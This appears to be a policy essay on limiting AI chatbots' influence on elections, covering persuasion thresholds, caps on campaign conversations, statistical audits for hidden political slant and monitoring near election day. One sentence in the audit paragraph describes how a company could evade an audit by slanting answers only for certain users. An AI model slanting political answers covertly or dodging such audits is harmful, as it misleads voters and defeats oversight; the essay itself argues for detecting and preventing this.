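Current models are persuasive enough to exceed the limit in a toss-up election. Suppose a conversation the day before the vote moves 10% of people toward a candidate, about the size of the effect in the better experiments. In an electorate of 100 million, 50,000 such conversations for the same candidate would be enough to reach the limit. A capability threshold strict enough to prevent this would apply to every leading chatbot. Developers could still use it to decide whether they need safeguards, but not to identify which of their models threaten an election. That depends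 on how people use the models, which developers can control more directly.

A developer could limit reach by capping the number of conversations in which a customer uses its model to campaign for one candidate. It can count conversations, though it can't measure a shift of 0.025 points. Google already treats the scale of a release as a risk factor, but total users is a poor guide here because a chatbot with 50 million users and no slant has less one-sided influence than a campaign tool with 100,000. A cap would also have to apply across companies, or a campaign could split its conversations among several models.

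Auditors can look for a hidden slant in a chatbot's answers without measuring its effect on voters. Suppose a fair chatbot would favor each of two candidates in half of its answers to balanced questions. If the real chatbot favors one of them in 52%, an auditor needs about 4,900 separate questions for an 80% chance of detecting the slant. Showing that its effect on voters is tolerable would take a trial with 50 million voters per arm. The audit wouldn't show how many votes the slant changed. A company could also evade the audit by slanting answers only for certain users, so auditors would need access to the model's hidden instructions and a sample of real answers.

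Developers should continue these checks after release, because they often change models and instructions. Google says it uses incident reports to update its risk assessments, and that a history of few incidents may justify weaker safeguards. Relying on incident reports makes sense for attacks that people notice, but not for elections, because nobody could tell from the result of a close race whether a chatbot had changed the winner. Developers should therefore monitor the slant of the chatbot's answers and any changes to its instructions, without waiting for evidence of harm.

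Protection should be strongest just before a vote. About 40% of a conversation's effect remains after a month, so a conversation on the last day affects the vote about two and a half times as much as one a month earlier. The share of Americans' conversations with Claude that were about elections was about ten times higher on Election Day 2026 than in late September. If those conversations were equally persuasive, a slant on the last day would have roughly 25 times the influence of the same slant a month or so earlier. In the final weeks, developers could avoid changing how their models answer political questions, except to correct errors, and have auditors test the models more often. They could do this for all elections, which would be simpler than deciding which ones are close.

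Most of this would currently be voluntary. Anterola and colleagues note that California penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, not for failing to meet a common standard. A company that sets no limit on manipulation therefore can't be penalized for exceeding one. The researchers propose a minimum standard for all companies, but say enforcing it would require an oversight body that can demand audits and impose penalties.
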